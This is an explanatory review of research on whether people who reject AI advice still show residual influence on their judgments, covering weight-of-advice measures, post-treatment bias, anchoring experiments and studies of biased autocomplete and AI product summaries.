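# Whether rejected AI advice still leaves lasting effects on human judgment

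## What it means to reject advice, and how a residual influence is measured

AI systems that recommend a conclusion but leave the decision to a person are common in medicine, finance and public administration. Lawmakers and designers treat the person's ability to reject the recommendation as a safeguard. How well it works depends partly on whether people who reject a recommendation decide as they would have if they had never seen it.

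Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells because a genetic test needs enough tumor DNA to be reliable. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. In a hypothetical case, a pathologist would have estimated 22% on her own, but she sees an AI estimate of 60%, dismisses it as far too high and writes 27%. An auditor would record that she rejected the AI's estimate. But her own estimate now puts the sample above the threshold, and a test on tissue with too little tumor DNA can miss a mutation. The task and threshold come from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts made such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI.

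The 60% is a recommendation (or advice), meaning a conclusion or action suggested to a person who makes the decision. Her 27% is a rejection (or override), meaning a final decision that differs from the recommendation and is made after seeing it. The residual influence is the difference between what a person decides after rejecting advice and what the same person would have decided without seeing it. Here it is five percentage points. It can also be negative. If she had written 18% out of irritation with the software, the residual influence would have been minus four points.

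Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists "Automation does not influence human judgment" among the wrong assumptions people make about such oversight. The right to override an output does not by itself remove the influence it may have on the overseer's judgment.

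### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Advice can change the current judgment, as when the pathologist writes 27% instead of 22%. It can also change later judgments made without advice, an effect called carryover. For example, her estimates may still run high when she reads the next day's slides with the software switched off. Finally, advice can change her reliance, which is how often or how strongly her decisions follow the advice. After one absurd figure, she may ignore the software for a month, or she may come to feel that she is good at catching its mistakes and check it less.

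These need separate measurements because they can move in opposite directions. A doctor who has stopped following a system may still have picked up from it an idea of what a normal slide looks like. A person's opinion of an adviser also doesn't determine how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Noticing an influence doesn't always prevent it, either. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognized that an AI's argument had influenced them, but their rankings still moved.

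In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It mostly explains why people fail to reject bad advice. When people reject bad advice but their judgment still shifts toward it, the more likely explanation is anchoring, in which a number or answer seen earlier influences a later estimate even when the person knows it is uninformative.

### The judge-advisor experiment

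Most of the measurements come from one experimental format, the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is simply the participant who makes the decision and has nothing to do with courts. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, describe the usual order of events. The judge makes a first estimate, then receives advice, then gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first. Researchers compare the two estimates and calculate the weight of advice:

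weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means that the person did not change their estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice completely. Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 46. The weight is (46 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 6/40 = 0.15. That person would say that they rejected the advice, and by the definition above they did, even though their estimate moved 15% of the way toward it.

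For comparison, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Recent figures for AI are in the same range. A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found weights of 41% for a personal AI and 44% for a human expert.

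Averages like these combine people who behave quite differently. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, reanalyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and sorted the responses into declining (a weight of exactly 0), adopting (exactly 1) and compromising (anything between). Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. If only a weight of 0 counts as rejection, then rejected advice by definition did not move the estimate, and any influence has to be found in some other measure. The broader definition used here also includes the person who went from 40 to 46. But because it includes someone who went from 40 to 79 as well, whom nobody would ordinarily describe as rejecting the advice, a study of residual influence should report how far from the advice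 its "rejecters" ended up.

Many studies of AI advice don't measure how much weight people give it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that experiments in this format often use AI models that predict a label, which lets researchers score reliance as either accepting or rejecting the output. Scored this way, the pathologist's 27% would count simply as a rejection.

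Yes-or-no decisions also cannot reveal a remaining pull toward a recommendation that someone rejected. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes each person by what they would decide under a recommendation of 1, under a recommendation of 0, and under none. Someone who rejects a recommendation of 1 decides 0. Without the recommendation, they would have decided either 0, in which case it did not change their decision, or 1, in which case it pushed them away from 1. To detect a pull toward the recommendation, researchers need a finer measure, such as a numerical estimate, a confidence rating, or the time and effort a person spent.

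### What the weight of advice leaves out

The formula works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If someone starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 79, the weight is 0.5, although the answer barely changed. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* avoided this by dropping cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart.

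The same study also truncated weights to the range from 0 to 1, which is common practice and a worse problem for anyone studying rejection. A person who goes from 40 to 36 after seeing advice of 80 has a weight of −0.1, which truncation changes to 0. If a group of rejecters start at 40 and the same advice has no effect on them, but on second thought half move to 44 and half to 36, their true average weight is 0. Truncation raises it to 0.05, wrongly suggesting that the advice had a small influence. Rosbach and colleagues discuss an alternative measure that divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction, so the move from 40 to 36 counts as a positive response of about 0.08.

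Advice can influence people without changing their estimates. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people often kept their original answer when the advice was near it, yet became more confident in that answer. The weight on the advice is then 0, but the added confidence may make them slower to look for further evidence. Advice can also change whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake withheld judgment about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. That result covers everyone who saw the advice, including those who took it. But if a participant who would have said "I don't know" instead gives an answer that contradicts the AI, the advice has changed their behavior even though they rejected it. No weight can be computed in that case because there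 is no first estimate.

Lastly, residual influence is defined relative to the decision the person would have reached without advice, and the first estimate only approximates that decision. People revise their answers on a second look even without advice. If the person who went from 40 to 46 would have moved to 43 just by thinking again, the advice accounts for only three of the six points.

### Why a simple comparison fails

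Comparing people who rejected the advice with people who never saw any can give the wrong answer, even in a perfectly run randomized experiment, because the people who reject advice are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 people are about to see advice recommending an estimate of 80. Sixty will reject it and forty will accept it. The sixty tend to have lower initial estimates, which is partly why 80 seems wrong to them.

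| Group | People | Average without advice | Average after seeing 80 | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will reject | 60 | 46 | 49 | +3 |
| Will accept | 40 | 56 | 80 | +24 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |

The advice pulled the rejecters' average up by three points, from 46 to 49. A researcher cannot observe the unaided average of 46, because the rejecters saw the advice. The researcher can only compare their 49 with the mean of 50 from a second group of 100 people, similar on average, who saw no advice. The difference is −1, so the study would report that rejected advice has almost no effect or slightly repels people, when it actually attracted them.

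Statisticians call this post-treatment bias because it comes from sorting people by something they did after the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can be of any size and in either direction. The mistake is common. They found that 35 of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 conditioned on post-treatment variables in some way. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias, so a million participants would still give an estimate close to −1.

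There is a partial repair. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, define the effect of a treatment among those who would respond to it in a particular way, which for present purposes means those who would reject the advice if they saw it. The overall effect is a weighted average of the effects on the two groups, so in the example

11.4 = 0.6 × (effect on rejecters) + 0.4 × (effect on accepters)

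Random assignment reveals the 11.4, and counting the rejections reveals the 0.6 and 0.4. Only the effect on accepters is missing, and a researcher may be able to put sensible limits on it. The accepters ended at 80. If their unaided average lay somewhere between 52 and 60, the advice moved them by 20 to 28 points, and the effect on rejecters must then lie between about +0.3 and +5.7. That range is wide, but it excludes the false −1. (Assuming that accepters would have averaged 50, like everyone else, gives exactly −1, and this is the assumption that the simple comparison makes without announcing it.)

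Hazlett and colleagues also give limits that need no such guess. The rejecters make up 60% of the population, so their average unaided answer must lie between the mean of the lowest 60% of answers in the unaided group and the mean of the highest 60%. These limits are safe but often too wide to be informative.

### What a good design needs

Researchers should assign the advice at random. If doctors choose when to switch the software on, they may use it for the difficult slides, and then differences between aided and unaided readings partly reflect how difficult the slides are.

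The study also needs a first estimate from each person, or some other baseline, taken before the advice appears. A researcher can then compare someone who started at 40 and rejected the advice with unaided people who also started at 40. This removes much of the selection problem, but rejecters may still be more confident or more expert than others with the same starting point. The unaided group must also answer twice, or ordinary changes between a first and second answer will be mistaken for the influence of the advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, every expert worked alone first and with the AI two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's effect from normal variation between two readings of the same slide.

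Detecting carryover requires a later test with no advice on the screen. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) comes close to a model design. Students, 189 of whom entered the analysis, were randomly assigned to estimate distances between European capitals with advice from one fixed adviser, with advice from a new adviser each time, or with none. All three groups began with ten practice rounds without advice and gave two estimates in every round. In the practice rounds, the groups' first estimates were off by similar amounts, 60% to 66% on average. In the test rounds, first estimates were off by 70% in the group without advice, 49% with a fixed adviser and 46% with changing advisers. Participants gave these first estimates before seeing any advice on the distance in question, so the improvement had carried over from earlier rounds.

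The experiment did not separate advice that people rejected from advice that they took, so it shows carryover from advice in general. It also shows that a lasting influence can be a benefit. In a long series of cases, carryover makes the first estimate in each case a less reliable baseline. By round 15, that estimate already includes the effect of fourteen earlier pieces of advice, so a weight calculated from it measures only the added effect of the newest piece.

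Another approach is to give everyone advice but randomize its content. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choices. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Because both groups could revise, changes that people would make just from reconsidering cancel out. Four in five participants revised, and 95% of those moved toward the portfolio they had seen, on average about halfway. The paper concludes that classifying people as either accepting or rejecting AI advice describes its effect poorly. However, the 37% is an average over all participants, including those who never moved and those who adopted the recommendation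 outright.

The selection problem disappears only when everyone rejects the advice. If participants know that a number was drawn at random, or that the adviser has no information, practically all of them have reason to disregard it. Comparing those who saw the number with those who did not then estimates the residual influence directly.

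## Laboratory experiments on arbitrary numbers and advice known to be useless

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what became the standard demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

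A participant who said the true figure was below 65% had rejected 65 as an answer, and no participant had reason to think a wheel carried information about the United Nations. Yet the estimates differed by 20 points when the wheel's numbers differed by 55, a shift of about 36%. That is almost the same as the 37% in Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, where participants could reasonably take the recommendations seriously. The size of a shift therefore doesn't show whether people had a good reason to make it.

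### Advice that people have reason to discard

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, brought anchoring into the judge-advisor experiment. In four experiments, they told participants that certain advice was useless, but the participants still moved their estimates systematically toward it.

Some participants may have given the useless advice a little weight on purpose, because they doubted the experimenter or thought that even a poor adviser is sometimes right. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how much weight participants intended to give the advice. Suppose that people intend to move 5% of the way toward the advice but actually move 15%. Their intentions explain a third of the movement, and anchoring may explain the rest. The shift toward useless advice remained after this correction.

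The same experiments showed that the anchoring part of the shift did not depend on the quality of the advice. If that is right, people deliberately give good advice more weight, but they also drift toward it unintentionally, about as much as they would toward bad advice. Rejecting the advice would remove only the deliberate part. This is a reason to expect that ordinary advice, and not only advice an experimenter has labeled useless, still has some influence after people reject it.

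In a 2010 dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze told participants that the numbers they were shown came from a random number generator and had no validity. Participants still did not fully discount them. Schultze attributed this partly to participants' mistaken belief that the numbers had some validity, and partly to the way considering a number brings certain knowledge to mind. Better instructions might correct the mistaken belief but would not necessarily prevent the second process.

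Politeness is another possible explanation. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, reviews suggestions that people make token moves toward poor advice because ignoring it completely might offend the adviser or discourage them from helping again. This could explain some movement toward a human adviser's estimate, but not toward a randomly generated number. Participants might still want to please the experimenter who supplied the number. The experiments with real purchases described below help address this possibility, because pleasing the experimenter could cost participants money.

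*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) reports four experiments that presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Participants gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but these numbers still systematically affected their final judgments. It mattered whether the advice concerned the question the participant was answering, but not whether it supposedly came from a human or a computer.

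### When moving toward advice is a mistake

Most advice is not useless, and a sensible person will usually move toward it. If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination of their estimates gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

Here "error" means the standard deviation of the person's or the adviser's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the adviser's error is twice the person's, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the advice is a number that carries no information about the answer, the best weight is 0.

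The person in the earlier example first estimated 40, saw advice of 80 and settled on 46, which gave the advice a weight of 0.15. If the 80 came from a wheel of fortune, the whole six-point shift was a mistake and counts as bias. If it came from an adviser whose error was twice as large as hers, the same shift doesn't count as bias, because she should have moved further, to 48. She would then have moved too little even though she believed she was rejecting the advice.

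Collins makes this objection to an experiment that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022 as evidence of "anchoring bias" in people who use AI. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that an AI model was 85% accurate and showed them 15 training examples that fit this claim. They then reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 test cases, which reduced its accuracy there to 58%. Workers often followed the reversed predictions, but they were acting on what the researchers had told them. Collins argues that using apparently good information isn't a bias just because the information turns out to be bad. In a second experiment, workers with AI advice did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong and better when it was right. The changes that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow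 correct ones.

The objection is sound, and it rules out many experiments as evidence of bias, because they show only that people followed advice they had reason to believe. To demonstrate bias, researchers can either use a number that people know is uninformative, or measure the adviser's accuracy and show that people moved their judgments further than it justified.

Although people can give worthless advice too much weight, they tend to give informative advice too little. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people moved 39% of the way toward advice on average, compared with a benchmark of 50% for two equally good estimates. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants adapted to the quality of their advisers but still missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained. A person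 who rejects good advice but still moves slightly toward it may be more accurate than one who ignores it completely.

### How a dismissed number could affect an estimate

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations of anchoring, and they lead to different predictions about how long the effect should last.

According to the selective accessibility account, a person who asks whether an answer could be 65% tests the idea by looking for facts that would support it. She might think of several African countries that she knows are UN members. When she then makes her own estimate, these facts come to mind more easily than facts that point to a lower figure. Even if she has rejected 65%, her estimate draws on a skewed sample of what she knows. The effect could last as long as those facts remain easier to recall, even if she forgets the number.

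The insufficient adjustment account, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, holds that people start from the arbitrary number and move away from it in steps, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 45% if she started at 65%, and at 25% if she started at 10%. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, point out that this effect should disappear as the number fades from a person's mind. It could return only if the person remembered the number and started from it again.

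The third explanation, scale distortion, concerns how people translate an impression into a number. After someone has thought about 800 meters, 300 meters seems small, so she gives a larger number for the height of the Eiffel Tower than she otherwise would, even though her impression of the tower has not changed. The distortion is brief because the next number she considers on the same scale replaces it.

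Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this last prediction with 512 participants in Prague. A device like a slot machine generated a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, and participants said whether the object's height, length or distance in meters was larger or smaller. They estimated the measurements after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions separated each random number from the matching estimate. Estimates were still about 234 meters higher with the largest possible number than with the smallest. The number for the preceding object had an estimated effect of only 18 meters, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scale distortion would have produced the reverse pattern, with recent numbers mattering most. Bahník notes that scale distortion could still explain the results if participants formed their estimates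 during the comparisons and remembered them, which they might have done.

The adjustment account has also done badly in recent tests. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned it into a simple formula:

total adjustment = number of steps completed × size of each step

If people move away from an anchor in steps, those in a hurry should stay closer to it. A person who takes a five-point step every two seconds, for example, moves 15 points in six seconds but only 10 in four. Researchers found no such effect of time in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

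In the first of these studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Half of them had a two-minute limit for the whole task. Among people with the limit, estimates averaged 1,629 km longer after high hints than after low ones, compared with 1,507 km among people without it. That 122 km difference could easily be due to chance. The limit cut the typical time on the task by more than half, though Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adjusted their estimates faster instead of stopping sooner.

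In the researchers' second study, 290 participants marked the distances between cities on an on-screen line, and anchoring reversed, so that raising the anchor by 100 km lowered estimates by about 56 km. In the third, participants chose between two possible answers, and anchoring disappeared. So a number does not always pull judgments toward it, and whether it does may depend on how people give their answers. The researchers recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model but still consider models of this type the most promising.

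The remaining explanation, selective accessibility, fits Bahník's results and would explain a lasting effect. But Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified too, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key findings. Researchers have good evidence that anchoring happens but no well-supported explanation for it. This makes the effects of rejected AI advice harder to predict, because the proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions about whether a delay, a distraction or a second number would remove the influence.

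### Findings that did not replicate

The more surprising claims about anchoring have replicated least well. In 2006, Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen reported that numbers shown too briefly to notice could shift the estimates of people under time pressure. Röseler and colleagues cite two close, preregistered replications with high statistical power that both failed. Bahník similarly concludes that studies tend not to replicate when they support numeric priming, the idea that merely encountering a number brings similar numbers to mind.

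The standard procedure, in which people compare a number with the quantity they are about to estimate, has replicated much better. Yoon and Fong cite a mass replication project that found stronger effects on factual estimates than the original studies had. Results for prices are mixed. Bergman and colleagues found in 2010 that random numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no such effect in 2012.

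This pattern suggests that a number has little effect unless a person considers it as a possible answer. Someone who reads a recommendation and rejects it has done this, but someone who never noticed the recommendation, or who saw an unrelated figure elsewhere on the screen, probably has not.

Researchers also cannot yet identify the people who are most susceptible to anchoring. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues* (2025), reanalyzed three published experiments with 344 participants. Individual differences in advice taking were highly reliable, so people who relied heavily on advice for some questions tended to do so for others, but individual differences in anchoring had no reliability. The average anchoring effect can still be real, but a hospital or agency could not use individual anchoring scores to select reviewers who resist it.

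### How long the effect lasts

Two studies using general knowledge questions, by Mussweiler in 2001 and by Blankenship and colleagues in 2008, found anchoring a week after people had seen the number. According to Yoon and Fong, it made no difference whether participants first gave an estimate right after seeing the number or a week later. The effect did not last when people had to perform a second mental task while considering the number. Thinking about a number may therefore help make its influence last, so considering it carefully before rejecting it may not prevent a lasting effect.

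Yoon and Fong followed people for longer and put real money at stake. In their first study, 150 students completed three sessions. Each student drew a random price between $0 and $99 and said whether they would buy each of six items at that price. The items included a cordless mouse, a humidifier, an art book and a restaurant dinner. The students then stated the most they would pay for each item.

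Each student had a 5% chance that the experimenters would carry out one of their decisions, using an $80 budget. If that decision was a stated maximum price, the experimenters drew a new random price, and the student bought the item at that price if the maximum was higher. Students did best by stating their true maximum and ignoring the first random price, because overstating it risked paying more than the item was worth to them and understating it risked missing a good deal.

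In the first session, every extra dollar in the random price raised the students' stated maximum by about 24 cents. A week later, half of the students valued the items again, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone returned for a final valuation either four or eight weeks after the first session, without seeing the random price again. By then the effect was about 12 cents per dollar, and among those who returned at eight weeks it was still 14 cents. Most of the decline happened in the first week, and Yoon and Fong found no significant decline after that. A student who had drawn $80 instead of $20 would have stated a maximum about $14 higher on the first day and about $7 higher at the final valuation.

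One explanation is that people remember their first answers and repeat them. To test this, the researchers ran a second study online with 628 participants and did not ask half of them for a maximum price until a week after seeing the random prices. These people had no earlier valuation to repeat, yet the random prices affected them about as much as they affected the other half at that point. The effect also showed no significant decline over the following week.

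The effect doesn't seem to depend on remembering the random price either. At the end of the first study, only 41 of the 146 students who guessed at their random price got it right, and the effect was not significantly weaker among those who got it wrong. This is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers did not control who remembered. But in the second study, they gave some participants a different price for each item, which made the prices harder to remember, and the effect did not change significantly.

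The third study, with 362 online participants, included a group who never saw a random price, which let the researchers measure each influence against unaided valuations. They classified a random price as low if three-quarters of the unaided group would pay more than that for the item, and high if three-quarters would pay less.

| Random price | Difference from unaided group, same day | Difference one week later |
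|---|---|---|
| Low | −$18.47 | −$13.30 |
| Middle | −$6.50 | −$6.95 |
| High | +$5.27 | −$0.31 |

The effect of high prices had disappeared after a week, while most of the effect of low prices remained. People who had seen low or middle prices also changed their answers less between the two sessions than people who had seen no price. Yoon and Fong interpret this as "imprinting", in which the random price helps people form a valuation that they later return to as their own. Real incentives made no significant difference, though each participant had only about a 3% chance of having to buy anything.

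In these experiments, people valued the same items again, so the results concern how long an influence on one judgment lasts rather than whether it carries over to new ones. Arbitrary numbers seem to carry over little. In Bahník's experiment, the number for one object barely affected the estimate for the next. Informative advice can also improve judgments of new cases, as when the students in the capital-city experiment made better first estimates of new distances. According to Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, people who learn the true populations of some countries also make better estimates for others, and the improvement can last at least four months. A lasting effect is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

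### How far a random price resembles rejected advice

A random price resembles rejected advice in that people consider a number, have reason to disregard it and usually give a different one. The strength of the resemblance depends on what the advice recommends. If we treat the random price as a suggested valuation, almost everyone rejected it, including people who saw a low price and were willing to pay more. The lasting effect of low prices is then an example of residual influence. This interpretation fits an AI that estimates a quantity, such as the share of tumor cells on a slide.

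If the random price instead stands for a recommendation to buy, people reject it by refusing to buy. Most people presumably refused at the high prices, which are the ones whose effect vanished within a week. This reading fits an AI that recommends an action, and it gives much less support to the idea that rejected advice has lasting effects.

Valuations may also be unusually easy to influence. There is no correct answer to how much a humidifier is worth to someone, and many people have never thought about it. Bahník suggests that answering the first question may force them to construct a value, which they later recall. A doctor reading a scan may be harder to influence, because the doctor is trained and there is a fact to discover. However, an AI system, unlike a random price, can give reasons that a person may remember after rejecting its conclusion.

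Schweickart found that advice had little effect on participants' memory of their own answers when they chose to reject it. In one experiment, 176 students answered 24 factual questions, saw an estimate that supposedly came from another student, and answered again. They then had to recall their first answers in a surprise test. When students had adopted the advice or compromised with it, their mistaken recollections shifted toward it, but when they had rejected it by repeating their first answer exactly, their mistaken recollections shifted little or not at all.

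Students who rejected the advice also recalled their first answers more often. For students who did not see their first answer again while considering the advice, Schweickart's statistical model implies correct recall about 90% of the time after rejection, 60% after compromise and 54% after adoption. Part of this gap comes from the design. Someone who has forgotten her first answer can repeat it only by luck, so those counted as rejecters mostly remembered it well already. When the first answer was on the screen with the advice, the gap was much smaller, with correct recall at about 89%, 76% and 80%.

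In two other experiments, students estimated the populations of countries and received advice about some of them. Most students then changed their estimates for the remaining countries too, but those who frequently rejected the advice did not. That group was small (7.6% of participants in one experiment), so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

Schweickart and colleagues modified the standard anchoring task by asking people whether the number was a good or bad estimate. Anchoring was large among those who called it good and almost absent among those who called it bad. The researchers conclude that people have considerable control over how they use numbers, and that anchoring comes mainly from those who find the number plausible.

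This comparison has the selection problem described in the previous section. People who call a high number bad would mostly have guessed low anyway, and people who call a low number bad would mostly have guessed high, which could hide a real pull toward the numbers. Schweickart's evidence from the recall test is harder to dismiss because it compares each person's recollection with their own first answer, but the test was given in the same session as the advice. A preliminary follow-up found the same pattern after 30 minutes, far less than the weeks over which Yoon and Fong tracked the effects of their random prices.

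## Experiments with AI suggestions that were declined or later withdrawn

Unlike a random price, which is only a number, an AI's suggestion often comes with reasons, and a person may read them before declining it. Writing assistants are convenient for studying the effects because the software records which suggestions each person accepted.

### Autocomplete that people ignored

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

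Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including several from the 2023 team, published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier version was titled *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without help. A second group saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words, which they could insert with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete.

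Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group without help. A list of the same information had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested text, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. The half-point figure is an average over everyone who saw the suggestions, so it doesn't show how far this group moved. Suppose the average was 0.45 points. This group would have moved by about 0.57 points if the rest moved by 0.4, but hardly at all if the rest moved by 0.64.

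Comparing the non-accepters with the unaided group would not settle whether the AI influenced the non-accepters, because they selected themselves. They may have disliked standardized testing from the start, which would hide some of the AI's influence, or they may have declined the suggestions because they already had plenty to say in favor of testing, which would exaggerate that influence.

The second experiment addressed part of this problem by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw biased suggestions shifted from their earlier positions toward the views the suggestions favored, while the unaided group did not shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift occurred across the topics, even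 among people who used none of the suggested text.

Even with these earlier opinions, a shift toward the AI's position may not be an effect of its suggestions. The people most strongly opposed to that position may have been the most likely to decline everything the AI suggested. Extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people answer the same question again, so these people might have moved toward the AI's side without seeing any suggestions.

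### What it means to decline a suggestion

A participant who doesn't press tab hasn't clearly rejected the suggestion. She may not have read it, or she may have liked the idea and put it in her own words. In the second case she followed the advice, even though the suggestion was logged as declined.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs that AI suggestions often influence what people write even when they don't accept them. They analyzed 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the writer had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers controlled for accepted text. Part of this link could run the other way, because the model bases its suggestions on what a person has already typed, so someone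 already heading toward a topic is more likely to see a suggestion about it.

The interviews make it more plausible that the suggestions influenced writers. The assistant typically offered text after a pause of about two seconds, which may be just when a writer is searching for the next idea. Writers often began judging the AI's ideas before they had finished working out their own. They did not notice its influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

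Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments could not identify why attitudes shifted, and gave three possible reasons. People may change their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Only the last could affect someone whose essay did not lean toward the AI's position at all. This explanation closely resembles the selective accessibility account of anchoring, which has not done well in recent tests.

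In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group's attitudes shifted any less. Telling people afterwards is the closest these experiments came to withdrawing advice, because it gave them a reason to discount what they had just read. They may not have tried to correct for an influence they did not think existed. Most participants denied that the assistant had affected their thinking, and roughly three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

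The experiments measured attitudes only shortly after people wrote, so they cannot show whether the shift lasted.

### Product summaries that people underrated

People can also underestimate the influence of a source they consider less useful. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its Amazon description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other.

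The researchers reversed the claims in some summaries to make them conflict with the reviews, for example by describing a camera's fast autofocus as slow. Participants' opinions moved toward the AI summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants ended up closer to the reviews, but the summary had more influence when they read it first.

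Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their judgments more. Someone may value reviews for their detail but get an overall impression from the summary. Still, a person who thinks she has mostly disregarded a summary could be wrong.

In the same experiment, customer reviews could replace a first impression formed from an AI summary, but an AI summary could not replace one formed from reviews. If this holds for other kinds of advice, reading independent evidence may remove more of the advice's influence than deciding to ignore it.

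### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Advice can also make people more willing to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that sensible use of a reliable tool could not explain a change in behavior.

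In the last experiment, the AI's wrong answers appeared on screen automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for saying "I don't know".

| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, no AI advice | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Unpaid, AI advice | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Paid, no AI advice | 39% | 27% | 34% |
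| Paid, AI advice | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The AI's answers were wrong, so anyone who answered correctly had rejected its advice. When mistakes cost them money, people with advice overrode the AI more often, and their share of right answers doubled from 7% to 14%. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people who had no advice.

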